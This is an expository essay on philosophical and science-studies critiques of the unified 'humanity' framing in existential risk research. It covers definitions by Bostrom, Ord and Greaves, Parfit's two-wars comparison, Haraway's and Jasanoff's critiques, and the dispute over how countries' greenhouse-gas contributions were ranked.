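# Whose catastrophe? Critiques of treating humanity as a single subject of existential risk

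## What existential risk means and how "humanity" enters its definition

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Since the early 2000s, researchers in existential risk studies have asked how likely such outcomes are and how people might prevent them. They mostly write about humanity as a single endangered party with a single future to lose. This is the unified-humanity framing, the practice of treating all humans, often together with their descendants, as one subject that suffers harm, acts or decides.

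Scholars in science and technology studies, Indigenous studies, Black studies, international relations and disaster research reject treating humanity as a single subject of existential risk. They argue that this framing hides who produces catastrophic danger, who bears it and who decides what to do about it. Judging their objection requires attention to what existential risk researchers mean by "humanity", because they often do not mean the human species.

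### What the definitions put at risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called a risk existential if the event would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition concerns a lineage of intelligent beings and what that lineage might later achieve, rather than *Homo sapiens* as a biological species. Bostrom later explained why, in a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces. He wrote that if our descendants evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe in any sense.

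His revised definition, from a 2013 paper that some writers cite as 2012, refers to "premature extinction" and to potential for "desirable future development". It includes "premature" because every lineage ends eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. The word "desirable" requires someone to make a value judgement about which futures are good.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, combined Bostrom's two clauses into one. He defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Ord singled out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, not because he thought only they count, and he meant "humanity" to include any new moral agents that humans might create. In an interview for the Future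 of Life Institute's *The Precipice* podcast, he allowed that it might also include beings that came before *Homo sapiens*. So Ord values humanity largely as an agent that can push the world towards what is good, which differs from the ordinary idea of a victim.

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reached a similar definition by rejecting narrower ones. She began with the extinction of the human species, found "species" too narrow for the same reason Bostrom did, and moved to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". That still excludes cases in which people survive, such as a remnant living at subsistence level after a nuclear war, or a world under permanent totalitarian rule. To include them, she defined existential catastrophe in terms of value. On one candidate definition, it is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction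 of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

One problem with this version is that nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could know whether it was permanent. As Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already offered a way round this in 2015 by defining the catastrophe as a loss of *expected* value, the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the future is worth V without the takeover, and the new regime has a 90 percent chance of lasting for ever, with a value near zero, and a 10 percent chance of falling soon enough for the full V to return. Expected value drops from V to about 0.1V on the day of the takeover, so the event counts as an existential catastrophe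 even if the regime later falls.

V is a single total for the whole future. An evaluator may include fairness in it, but the definition does not require that, and two futures with the same total count the same regardless of who benefits. Greaves acknowledges that the approach measures how bad outcomes are against extinction, and that people who disagree about the ethics of creating new lives will disagree about how bad extinction is.

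The philosopher Adrian Currie, whom Beard and Torres quote, uses the term more loosely. He takes an existential risk to be, at bottom, "a threat to some thing's existence". This definition requires specifying the thing, which could be the human species or something else.

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not it ends the species. Existential risk is its extreme case. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, found no settled definition of either term. They list several thresholds for a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at 10 percent of the world's population. Luke Kemp and colleagues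 raised it to 25 percent in 2022 and also required severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

The choice of threshold affects which disasters count. Covid-19, with about 7 million recorded deaths and upper estimates near 20 million, may meet the lowest threshold but falls far short of the others. The influenza of 1918 killed at most 5.4 percent of the people then alive. Because the percentages refer to the world population, a people of a few million could disappear entirely without bringing the death toll near those percentages. A definition from the Future of Life Institute, also in the review, includes disasters that leave the survivors unable to rebuild society "to current standards of living", but it does not specify which countries' standards count, and these differ enormously.

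### Scope, severity and the "ripples" passage

Bostrom based his 2002 definition on a grid that sorted risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would fare, now usually called severity). He called a risk endurable if the group could recover or find ways to cope. He called it terminal if the event would annihilate its targets or cripple them irreversibly, so that they lost most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to.

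| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

The annihilation of a people is thus a "local terminal" risk, and Bostrom notes that this happened to several Native American nations. Permanent enslavement is another of his examples. Genocide and human extinction fall in the same severity category and differ only in the size of the group affected. That difference excludes genocide from existential risk by definition, and *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical study *Calamity Theory*, objects to this exclusion.

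As Bostrom acknowledges, where an event falls on the grid depends on whose losses one counts. A Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential but might be terminal for the cities most likely to be hit. These classifications are consistent, but calling a risk existential presupposes that one has already chosen humankind as a whole as the group whose losses count.

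His later version of the grid, which Sundaram and Mani reproduce, extends scope over time by adding "trans-generational" and "pan-generational" above "global". A harm is existential only if it is crushing or worse for all generations to come. A disaster that ruined the life of every person now living but spared their descendants would not qualify.

Beard and Torres took their title from a passage shortly after the 2002 grid. In it, Bostrom lists disasters that people have lived through, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He grants that they were tragic for those immediately affected, but argues that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not significantly change the total of human suffering or happiness or determine the species' long-term fate.

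Those are two separate reasons. The species clearly survived, but whether two world wars significantly changed the total of human suffering depends on how large a change counts as significant. The passage is also part of a narrower argument, that societies learned to manage familiar dangers by trial and error and cannot learn that way from their own extinction. That argument would hold even if past disasters mattered enormously.

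### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, each with its own definitions, values and methods. The first, which they date from Bostrom's 2002 paper, drew on transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that most increases the sum of well-being, if need be by adding more happy beings. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support some 10^38 worthwhile simulated lives per century. His classification of disasters followed from these two views. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct, while in a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into something posthuman. On his account, a world full of people who stayed human forever would therefore be an existential disaster.

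After 2009, effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with given resources, brought money, recruits and new institutes to the field. Many of its members adopted longtermism, which gives priority to improving the far future because most of the people who will ever live may live then. They dropped the first wave's commitment to transhumanism but kept its calculations, now framed as expected value. Researchers in both waves typically studied how one cause, such as an asteroid or a pathogen, could lead to one global outcome.

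Researchers from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy have since brought in an approach that pays more attention to whole systems and to a range of ethical views. They separate the hazard (the damaging event) from exposure (who or what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them), and they point out that a small shock can bring down a fragile system. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher among these researchers, holds that extinction would be bad because of what it would do to "living, breathing human beings" rather than because of the loss of future value. Exposure and vulnerability differ between groups of people, so these terms at least let researchers ask who would be harmed.

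The scheme is rough. Beard and Torres, who place themselves in the systemic wave, say that the waves are not schools, that none has replaced another, and that many scholars have moved between them. Sundaram and Mani follow their account but move Bostrom's work from the first wave to the second.

The two reviews agree more closely on who does the research. Beard and Torres describe the community as overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, although it claims to work for all humanity. Sundaram and Mani searched a large publication database and found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 percent of the literature and authors in Africa for 1.1 percent. These figures are approximate because the search covered only English-language academic work, and much of the field's output appears in reports and forum posts, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by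 these omissions.

### Science and technology studies

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how both shape society. Its practitioners observe laboratories, expert committees and standards bodies at work, and ask why one way of measuring or classifying something won out over the alternatives. One of its central ideas is co-production, which Sheila Jasanoff did most to develop. It holds that people make their ways of knowing the world and their ways of ordering society together, and that neither comes first. For example, scientists had to combine temperature readings from thousands of places into a global mean before governments could negotiate a limit on it, and the negotiations gave the number authority and gave governments a reason to fund it. Someone can accept this without doubting that the planet is warming, but they will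 ask who assembled the global figure, with what tools, and what it leaves out. They will ask the same questions about "humanity".

### Humanity as victim, cause and decider

The word "humanity" has at least three roles in writing on existential risk. This division is a way to organize the explanation and does not come from any of the authors above.

Humanity is the victim when a catastrophe destroys or cripples it, and Bostrom describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". It is the cause when it creates the danger. According to the abstract of Ord's chapter *Existential risk* (2020), humanity in the twentieth century "started creating its own existential risks". Humanity is the decider when it chooses a response, and Ord describes humans as beings who can "examine the world and decide to do what is best".

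The people a hazard threatens, those who cause it and those who respond to it can be different parties. In Bostrom's account, nuclear war threatens humankind, but the arsenals that created the threat belonged to the United States and the Soviet Union. An asteroid threat has no human cause. Bostrom also says that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk, which leaves open who would act.

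A critique of one role therefore does not necessarily apply to the others. If a few governments and companies produce most of the danger, it is misleading to say that humanity produces it, but extinction would still kill everyone. The fact that extinction would kill everyone also does not give any group the authority to decide for everyone. Criticizing the victim role requires a separate argument, for example that the death of all humans would also end many distinct peoples, a loss that a single total of lives or value leaves out.

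## The case for treating humanity as one subject

Defenders of treating humanity as one subject think extinction would destroy something beyond the lives of the people it killed. If those deaths were the only thing that made extinction bad, it would be the largest massacre in history, and we could explain what was wrong with it without treating humanity as a separate subject. Defenders disagree about what else would be lost, and some of their arguments depend on there being a single subject much more than others do.

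### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He supposed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

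If only deaths matter, most people are right that the first step is worse. The world had about 4.8 billion people in 1984, so the first step would have killed roughly 4.75 billion and the second another 48 million. But the second step also ends human history. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that billion years were a day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up about 0.4 seconds.

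The argument assumes that the 1 percent who survive the smaller war rebuild civilisation. If they never did, that war would already have destroyed most of the future's value, and killing them too would add less to the loss. The comparison is the same whether the survivors come from every country or from one, as long as civilisation would last equally long and go equally well.

Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have enjoyed. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would mourn the loss of future achievements in the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which Parfit described as the advance towards "a wholly just world-wide community". Someone who cares about justice above all therefore has a reason to fear extinction too, although on this argument, present injustice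 is mainly a reason to want more time.

Parfit's argument does not depend on humanity being a victim. The people who would have lived after the war never exist, so nobody has harmed them. Earlier in the book he had argued that our choices affect which people are born, and that moral judgements about the far future must therefore rest on how many people live and how good their lives are, rather than on harm to particular individuals. On this view extinction is a terrible outcome even though most of the loss falls on no one, and calling humanity the victim is convenient shorthand for that loss.

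Another of Parfit's ideas could support the claim that humanity is a single subject in more than name. He held that a person, like a nation, is nothing more than a set of connected parts. If so, being made of parts does not by itself disqualify humanity as a subject. Parfit did not draw this conclusion, however, and the experiences within one life are far more tightly connected than the lives of strangers on different continents.

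### Bostrom's numbers

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) quoted Parfit's comparison and put figures on it. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. That gives at least 10^16 future lives (10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2). Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then have the same expected value as saving at least 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

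Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them, he estimated 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He then gave that figure only a 1 percent chance of being right and considered a reduction in risk of 10^-20. He valued this reduction at 10^20 lives, but the multiplication gives 10^30. A reader who could not reproduce his result asked about it in a forum question, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. The error understates Bostrom's case by a factor of ten billion but does not change his conclusion.

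He used these sums to derive a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. He recommended it to people acting out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole" and granted that there are other moral ends.

Bostrom explicitly assumed impartiality over time, meaning that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists. Anyone who thinks we owe much more to existing people than to possible ones will reject this assumption and exclude nearly all of the 10^16 lives from the calculation. They would still have reason to worry about the deaths of everyone now alive.

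Bostrom also assumed that value is additive, so that two similar lives are worth exactly twice as much as one, no matter who lives them. To show how far an existential catastrophe would exceed anything in memory, he printed a graph of world population over the past century, on which the two world wars, the influenza of 1918 and the Holocaust are barely visible. The graph supports his point about the size of the future, but because it plots only the total population, the murder of a people is very hard to see on it.

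The remaining premise, that the future could be very large, is partly a matter of fact. To reach those 10^16 lives, humanity has to survive every century along the way. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, starting with this cumulative risk. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre shows the effect with a small model. If the risk of catastrophe is r in every century and the value of one century is v, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. (One way to get this result is to let the first century be worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on.) With a risk of 20 percent per century, even removing this century's risk completely is worth only five times the value of a single century, because humanity would probably die out in one of the next few. If later centuries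 are no better than this one, the gain falls to v.

Bostrom's argument works best if the risk is high now and people can later push it close to zero and keep it there, so a high estimate of the danger does not by itself strengthen his case. Ord believes people can do this. In a 2019 talk, he put the total risk for the coming century at about one in six, but he also described a state of "existential security" in which risk is low and stays low. At one in a million per century, humanity would last about a million centuries on average. The size of the expected value therefore depends heavily on a political question, whether states and companies could cooperate well enough to reach that state.

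People can also reject Bostrom's arithmetic and still think that human extinction would be uniquely bad. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a vast, broadly shared project, or a network of overlapping projects. Adams included particular cultural traditions among these projects, "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". Ord lists five grounds for concern: the deaths of people now alive, the loss of the future, what we owe to earlier generations, the vices that recklessness about extinction would reveal, and the possibility that only humans can steer the universe towards what is good. None of these reasons requires adding up 10^16 lives. But without that sum, they do not show that the tiniest reduction in existential risk outweighs saving a billion people, and Bostrom concedes that moral theories may differ greatly on how much priority existential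 risk deserves.

### Taking the perspective of humanity

Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, also observes that people mostly approach ethics by asking what they should do as individuals. Sometimes they ask what their country should do, and in recent centuries they have begun to ask what the world should do. He wants to go further and consider humanity across its whole existence, including the hundred billion people who came before us, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote, and all the generations to come.

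To make this easier to imagine, Ord compares humanity to one person. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, which would make humanity 16 in a life of 80 years. He thinks adolescence fits, because humanity is quickly growing stronger and is careless about long-term consequences. In the 2019 talk, however, he measured humanity against the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will remain habitable and placed it in "its earliest infancy". The two ages differ only because he assumed different lifespans, so the comparison cannot show that humanity is immature. Evidence for that has to come from how people handle dangerous technologies.

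In *The Precipice*, Ord extends the idea of an adolescent's character to civilisation. He suggests viewing humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time" and asking whether it is patient, prudent or wise. He calls such traits civilisational virtues and vices. In the talk, he said that humanity shows a "staggering deficiency" of these virtues by risking its whole future.

Ord does not think humanity is a coherent agent, but he replies that no collective agent is fully coherent, and people still talk sensibly about a company's interests or a country's priorities. The parallel is weaker than he suggests, because a company has directors who can sign contracts for it and a country has a government, while humanity has neither. Still, much of what Ord wants requires only an analogy. Someone can observe that the world's governments spend too little on preventing pandemics, call this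 imprudent and look for a remedy without supposing that humanity made a decision.

Treating humanity as one subject is harder to defend when it comes to blame. If humanity is guilty of recklessness, then a farmer in a country without nuclear weapons seems to share the guilt of the governments that built them. Ord's remark that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control" has the same difficulty. The remark is true in that most of the danger comes from human action, but no person or institution has that control.

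Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, examines whether humanity could literally be an agent. The answer depends partly on what it takes for a group to have a virtue. On a loose account, a group only has to behave well reliably, whatever its members intend, so even a market that makes everyone richer by accident could qualify. On a stricter account, the members must commit themselves to a good end because it is good. Sandberg cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a sign that people can sometimes achieve this kind of coordination worldwide. But he finds humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable" because global institutions have too little control over states. He thinks humanity might become an autonomous agent in the future.

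Sandberg notes that nobody can choose to leave human civilisation. If a collective subject required its members' explicit agreement, humanity would therefore not be one, but he argues that such agreement may be unnecessary. He also doubts that a civilisation can be harmed in its own right, because it is hard to imagine one suffering while all its members are doing fine. So even if humanity became a real agent, it would not necessarily be a victim distinct from the people in it.

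### Counting everyone

One argument for treating humanity as a single subject is egalitarian. If the aim is to protect humanity, a death in Lahore counts as much as a death in London. A government planning for national security, by contrast, asks what threatens its own citizens and may accept deaths elsewhere to protect them. Nuclear deterrence, for example, works by threatening to kill the inhabitants of foreign cities. The egalitarian argument does not assume that the future will be enormous or that humanity is a collective agent. Extinction would also leave no group safe, so even people who care only about their own nation have a reason to prevent it.

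The case for treating humanity as one subject took its modern form in response to the hydrogen bomb. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories, nearly all scientists, disagreed about the Cold War. They wrote that they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent, or creed" but as members of a species whose survival was in doubt. They argued that governments should stop asking how their side could win, because a war with hydrogen bombs would be disastrous for every side. The political scientist Nathan Sears later built a theory of "existential security" on similar concerns, and the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty has argued that climate change also forces people to think of themselves as a species.

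The signatories anticipated an objection to their own language, that the word "mankind" feels vague and abstract. They complained that people hardly realise the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren rather than to "a dimly apprehended humanity". They used the universal term to make people notice a threat to actual lives. They also expected people to die in different ways, a minority suddenly and the majority slowly from disease.

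The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that the bomb had changed what humanity is. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956; roughly, "the obsolescence of human beings"), he wrote that people had always known that every individual dies, but that now humanity as a whole could be killed. He believed that people could no longer imagine or feel the effects of what they were able to make, which he called the Promethean gap. For Anders, as for Russell, humanity was united by a shared danger that most people had failed to grasp, and neither claimed that people already shared a culture or a government.

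The egalitarian argument is persuasive about the extinction of people now alive, but it applies less well to disasters that some groups would survive and others would not. It also fits awkwardly with Bostrom's calculation. Each living person counts equally in his total of 10^16 lives, but the eight billion people alive today make up less than one millionth of that total, so they have almost no effect on the result.

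### Living people, the species and its successors

These arguments use "humanity" for different things. Russell and his co-signatories meant living people and their near descendants. Parfit meant the whole history of civilisation, and Bostrom includes beings who might replace our species. A parent who fears for her children may agree that humanity must survive, but she may be less willing to agree if humanity could count as having survived after machines had replaced her descendants.

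Philip Højme's *Whose Survival?* (2019) uses an example to criticise Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. In his example, an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months, and the only hope is to send some spacecraft to start a colony elsewhere. Højme expects most of the seats to go to people with money, power or connections, and notes that Cold War governments planned to save royalty, officials and senior officers first. If the colony flourished and its descendants realised humanity's potential, the impact would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even though almost everyone had died.

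Højme draws on Theodor Adorno's claim that a concept always leaves a remainder, something in the things it covers that it doesn't fit. In the asteroid case, the remainder is the people left on the ground. He also uses Judith Butler's idea of a grievable life, a life whose end would register as a loss. According to Butler, people who have no assurance of food, shelter, or help if they fall become ungrievable. Højme thinks concern for "Earth-originating intelligent life" does nothing for these people.

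Bostrom could reply that his definition classifies events and is not a rule for allocating seats. He can consistently condemn an auction as unfair, but he would need a principle other than maxipok to do so, because maxipok gives no reason to prefer a lottery to an auction if both give the colony the same chance of success.

Højme is less convincing when he claims that this view requires avoiding extinction whatever else is lost. He says Parfit compared extinction with the loss of 99.9 percent of the population, and he treats extinction as infinitely worse. Parfit's figure was 99 percent, and he called the difference very much greater, not infinite. Other considerations can outweigh a finite difference, although with numbers as large as Bostrom's they rarely would in practice.

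In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli asks what researchers mean when they warn of a threat to "us" or to "our" potential. People care about humanity's future at least partly because it is theirs. Researchers therefore need a meaning of "us" that includes some later species descended from humans but excludes a dangerous AI. Sauchelli compares two theories of what we are. Animalism holds that each of us is a human organism. The psychological approach holds that each of us is a mind or self, which continues through such things as memory, consciousness and character.

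Theories of personal identity differ on what would count as extinction. Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts, though their minds remain intact. An animalist would have to say that humanity had gone extinct, while a supporter of the psychological approach could say that everyone had survived. Conversely, if memory is essential to our survival, an event that erased everyone's memories but left their bodies healthy could be an existential catastrophe.

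The same disagreement affects the case of AI. A future containing only conscious AIs would be a future without us if we are organisms, but perhaps not if the right mental states can exist in a machine, because a conscious AI might then count as one of us. Sauchelli doubts that any current AI qualifies, because he is not convinced that a digital system could have the relevant kind of consciousness. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns wants the definition of humanity to include human bodies because their continuation may matter to people, but Sauchelli thinks she needs a stronger reason why this bodily kinship should guide practical choices. He treats "us" as the sum of many individuals throughout, so peoples and communities do not appear as possible subjects in his analysis.

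Bostrom and Ord can reply to the puzzle about successors that their definitions concern what is valuable about humanity's future, not humanity as a biological species. In *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, MichaelA (2020) states the definition this implies, that an existential catastrophe is the destruction of the long-term potential of humanity or its descendants to cause morally valuable outcomes.

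MichaelA considers defining existential catastrophe as the loss of potential value in the universe, without mentioning humanity. He rejects this because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or already exist elsewhere, and if it would create enough value without us, human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe. But keeping humanity in the definition means that an existential catastrophe might, in theory, not be bad at all. MichaelA accepts this odd result, partly to stay consistent with established usage. His definition therefore gives our own lineage a special place rather than tracking value alone.

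The reply also depends on a disputed view about which futures are valuable. Bostrom thinks it could be a catastrophe if humans never became posthuman, but others would see that outcome as preserving humanity. He acknowledges that our present ideas about value may be confused, so he argues for keeping options open so that later and wiser people can still find out which future is best and act on it. Ord similarly proposes a "long reflection", a period after the danger has passed in which people would compare possible futures before committing to one.

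This is a good answer to the charge that Bostrom is imposing his own values, because people who disagree about the ideal future can all want the choice to remain open. It is less useful to a people that a war or an epidemic might destroy before that choice is made, since they would have no part in the reflection.

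## The science-studies critique: how expertise makes a single humanity

Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) ask how anyone came to know humanity as a single thing. Defenders of the unified-humanity framing start from that single humanity and ask how much it could lose. Nobody can observe eight billion people at once, so specialists assemble them into one object with censuses, climate models, mortality tables and estimates of risk, deciding at each step what to count and what to leave out.

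The STS thesis is that "humanity at risk" is partly a product of this measuring, modelling and adding up. It also holds that the choices involved have political content, meaning that other defensible choices would have made different people look like victims, culprits or rightful decision-makers. The thesis does not deny the danger, since an engineered virus would kill people whether or not anybody had estimated its chances. But somebody has to decide whether to describe those deaths as a loss to humanity, to a region or to a people, and governments act on such descriptions.

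Most of the scholars behind this thesis wrote about other subjects, mainly climate change, and did not discuss existential risk studies. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry do discuss the field, and they regard adding everyone up into one humanity as performative, meaning that it helps to create the subject it describes. Applying the other scholars' work to existential risk extends it and needs its own defence.

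### The view from nowhere

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway called the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere" the god trick. One of her examples was a National Geographic Society anniversary volume that presented images of the outer planets as snapshots, as if the reader were simply looking, although technicians had reassembled and coloured them from digital signals sent by space probes. Critics can also find this pretence in talk of humanity.

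Haraway did not object to the instruments. She argued that all vision depends on some apparatus in some place, and that people who say where they are looking from can answer for what they report, while those who claim to see from nowhere avoid that responsibility. Contrary to the usual idea of objectivity, she therefore held that a partial view is the objective kind, provided the person who holds it can locate and defend it. She called such views situated knowledges.

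Bostrom's claim that the world wars were mere ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole looks like a clear case of what Haraway calls the god trick, since nobody has ever occupied that perspective. He based the claim on two measures he chose, total human happiness and the species' long-term fate, and a survivor of either war could reasonably choose others. But Bostrom does part of what Haraway asks by stating his assumptions about time and addition in his later work, where readers can find and reject them. The charge fits better when someone repeats his conclusions without the assumptions.

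Haraway's argument supports critics of the field less than they might expect. She called relativism, the view that every standpoint is as good as any other, the "perfect mirror twin" of the god trick, because relativists also avoid answering for a particular position. She preferred the viewpoints of people with little power, who are less likely to mistake their own view for the whole. But she warned against romanticising them and thought their claims needed the same scrutiny as anyone's. She wanted knowledge that could connect people across the whole Earth, but objected to building wholes by "summing and subsuming parts".

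She did not consider that extinction would leave no survivors to report on it from a particular place. Any account of it therefore has to abstract from experience to some degree, but researchers can still say whose losses they had in mind when they imagined it.

### What a global fact leaves out

In *A New Climate for Society*, Sheila Jasanoff (2010) argues that scientists have separated the global fact of climate change from the local reasons people have for caring about their surroundings. A farmer can notice that the rains came late, but she cannot notice climate change, which scientists detect through "aggregation and deletion, calculation and comparison" across more places and years than any community remembers. Their finding applies everywhere, so it doesn't describe any particular person's experience. Jasanoff thinks expert agreement alone cannot make people see the problem as urgent.

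Jasanoff traces this separation through community, polity, space and time. On community, she quotes a Brazilian who spoke at a public hearing of the Brundtland Commission, the United Nations body whose 1987 report popularized the term "sustainable development." "You talk very little about life, you talk too much about survival," the speaker said, adding that there were peoples in the Amazon who still lived and did not want to come down to the level of survival. Jasanoff reads this as a protest against experts who count people and lose sight of what they live for, though she admits that readers can now only guess what the speaker meant.

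The protest applies only in part to existential risk studies. Ord and Greaves both count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so they care about the value of humanity's long-term future as well as its survival. But an Amazonian people could lose its way of life completely without measurably affecting either.

On polity, Jasanoff observes that countries differ in the evidence they trust. In the twentieth century, British regulators were reluctant to judge risks to human health from animal tests, while American officials relied heavily on mathematical models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, has to earn trust without such a national tradition. On space, she argues that the idea of the Earth as one place also has a history. The Apollo photographs, which environmentalists adopted as an emblem of a fragile common home,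 came out of the Cold War space race. She thinks they circulated more widely and had more effect in the United States than elsewhere.

Jasanoff's remarks on time bear most directly on existential risk. Economists usually discount future losses, counting a loss for less the further off it is. Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government, used a low discount rate, and the American economist William Nordhaus objected that Stern was following an ethical ideal instead of observing how markets behave. Jasanoff thinks that choosing any rate means choosing whom to care about.

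Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives depends on the same choice, because he counts each life in full no matter when it is lived. His figures amount to ten million new lives a year. At an annual discount rate of 5 percent, the whole series is worth 200 million lives today (10^7 ÷ 0.05), far fewer than the eight billion people now alive. Few philosophers would defend discounting lives at a rate meant for money, and the case for a rate of zero is strong, but it is an ethical case that a demographer could not settle.

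Jasanoff wants people to hold the planetary and local views together rather than give up global knowledge, and her own examples suggest that global science can serve people with little power. In 2005 the Inuk activist Sheila Watt-Cloutier and 62 other named people petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights for relief from warming caused by the United States. Small island nations formed an alliance because rising seas threatened all of them. Both groups' cases depended on the abstract science that, in Jasanoff's account, strips climate of local meaning.

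### One set of emissions, two rankings

The easiest way to test whether a method of aggregation can have political content is to apply different methods to the same data. A dispute in 1990 and 1991 about greenhouse gases came close to such a test.

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming in 1987. Brazil, China and India were in the top five, along with the United States and the Soviet Union. Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* recounts that WRI attributed nearly half of the problem to developing countries, which astonished people who had blamed the North's heavy use of fossil fuels. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World: A Case of Environmental Colonialism* (1991).

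Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to how WRI treated natural sinks. Oceans, forests and soils absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and only the rest builds up in the atmosphere. Comparing countries' net contributions therefore requires deciding how much of this absorption to credit to each country. WRI gave credit in proportion to emissions, so the largest polluter received the largest credit. Agarwal and Narain gave it in proportion to population, because they regarded the sinks as common property in which every person has an equal share.

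A simplified calculation with two countries shows how much depends on this. In 1987, fuel and cement emissions were 1,200 million tonnes of carbon in the United States and 150 million in India, according to a study the United Nations University published online. Suppose, in round numbers, that the world emitted 6,000 million tonnes, the sinks absorbed 3,000 million, and the United States had 5 percent of the world's people and India 16 percent.

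| Million tonnes of carbon | United States | India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions | 1,200 | 150 |
| Credit in proportion to emissions | 600 | 75 |
| Net contribution | 600 | 75 |
| Credit in proportion to population | 150 | 480 |
| Net contribution | 1,050 | 0 (330 of credit unused) |

WRI's rule halves every country's figure, so the American contribution stays eight times as large as India's. Under the population rule, India's net contribution is zero and the American one is three quarters larger than under WRI's rule. On these round numbers, India could triple its emissions before using up its share. Agarwal and Narain concluded from their own data that India could double its emissions without threatening the climate.

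One critic, whose reply appears in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, argued that the basic flaw was dividing natural sinks by population, which has nothing to do with them. The critic added that developing countries' allowances would keep growing because most population growth was taking place there, but granted that there was justice in the political argument. The objection is reasonable, but it counts equally against WRI, because emitting more carbon does not give a country more ocean. Chemists' measurements of how much the sinks absorb cannot determine who is entitled to them.

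WRI's ranking was also affected by its choice to count deforestation, which raised Brazil's position, and methane, much of which in India came from rice fields and cattle. According to the United Nations University study, the United States emitted 7.9 times as much carbon dioxide as India but only 1.4 times as much methane. When the two gases are combined by their warming effect, the ratio is 4.4 over 100 years and 2.9 over 20 years. Counting accumulated emissions per head raises the ratio. For 1986 it is 55 on that basis, compared with 8.3 for the two countries' carbon dioxide emissions in that year.

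The study also estimated that if Americans cut their emissions per head by 1.5 percent every year for 39 years, the ratio of accumulated emissions per head projected for 2025 would fall only from 16 to 14. Changing the index had a far larger effect on the result than these cuts would have had.

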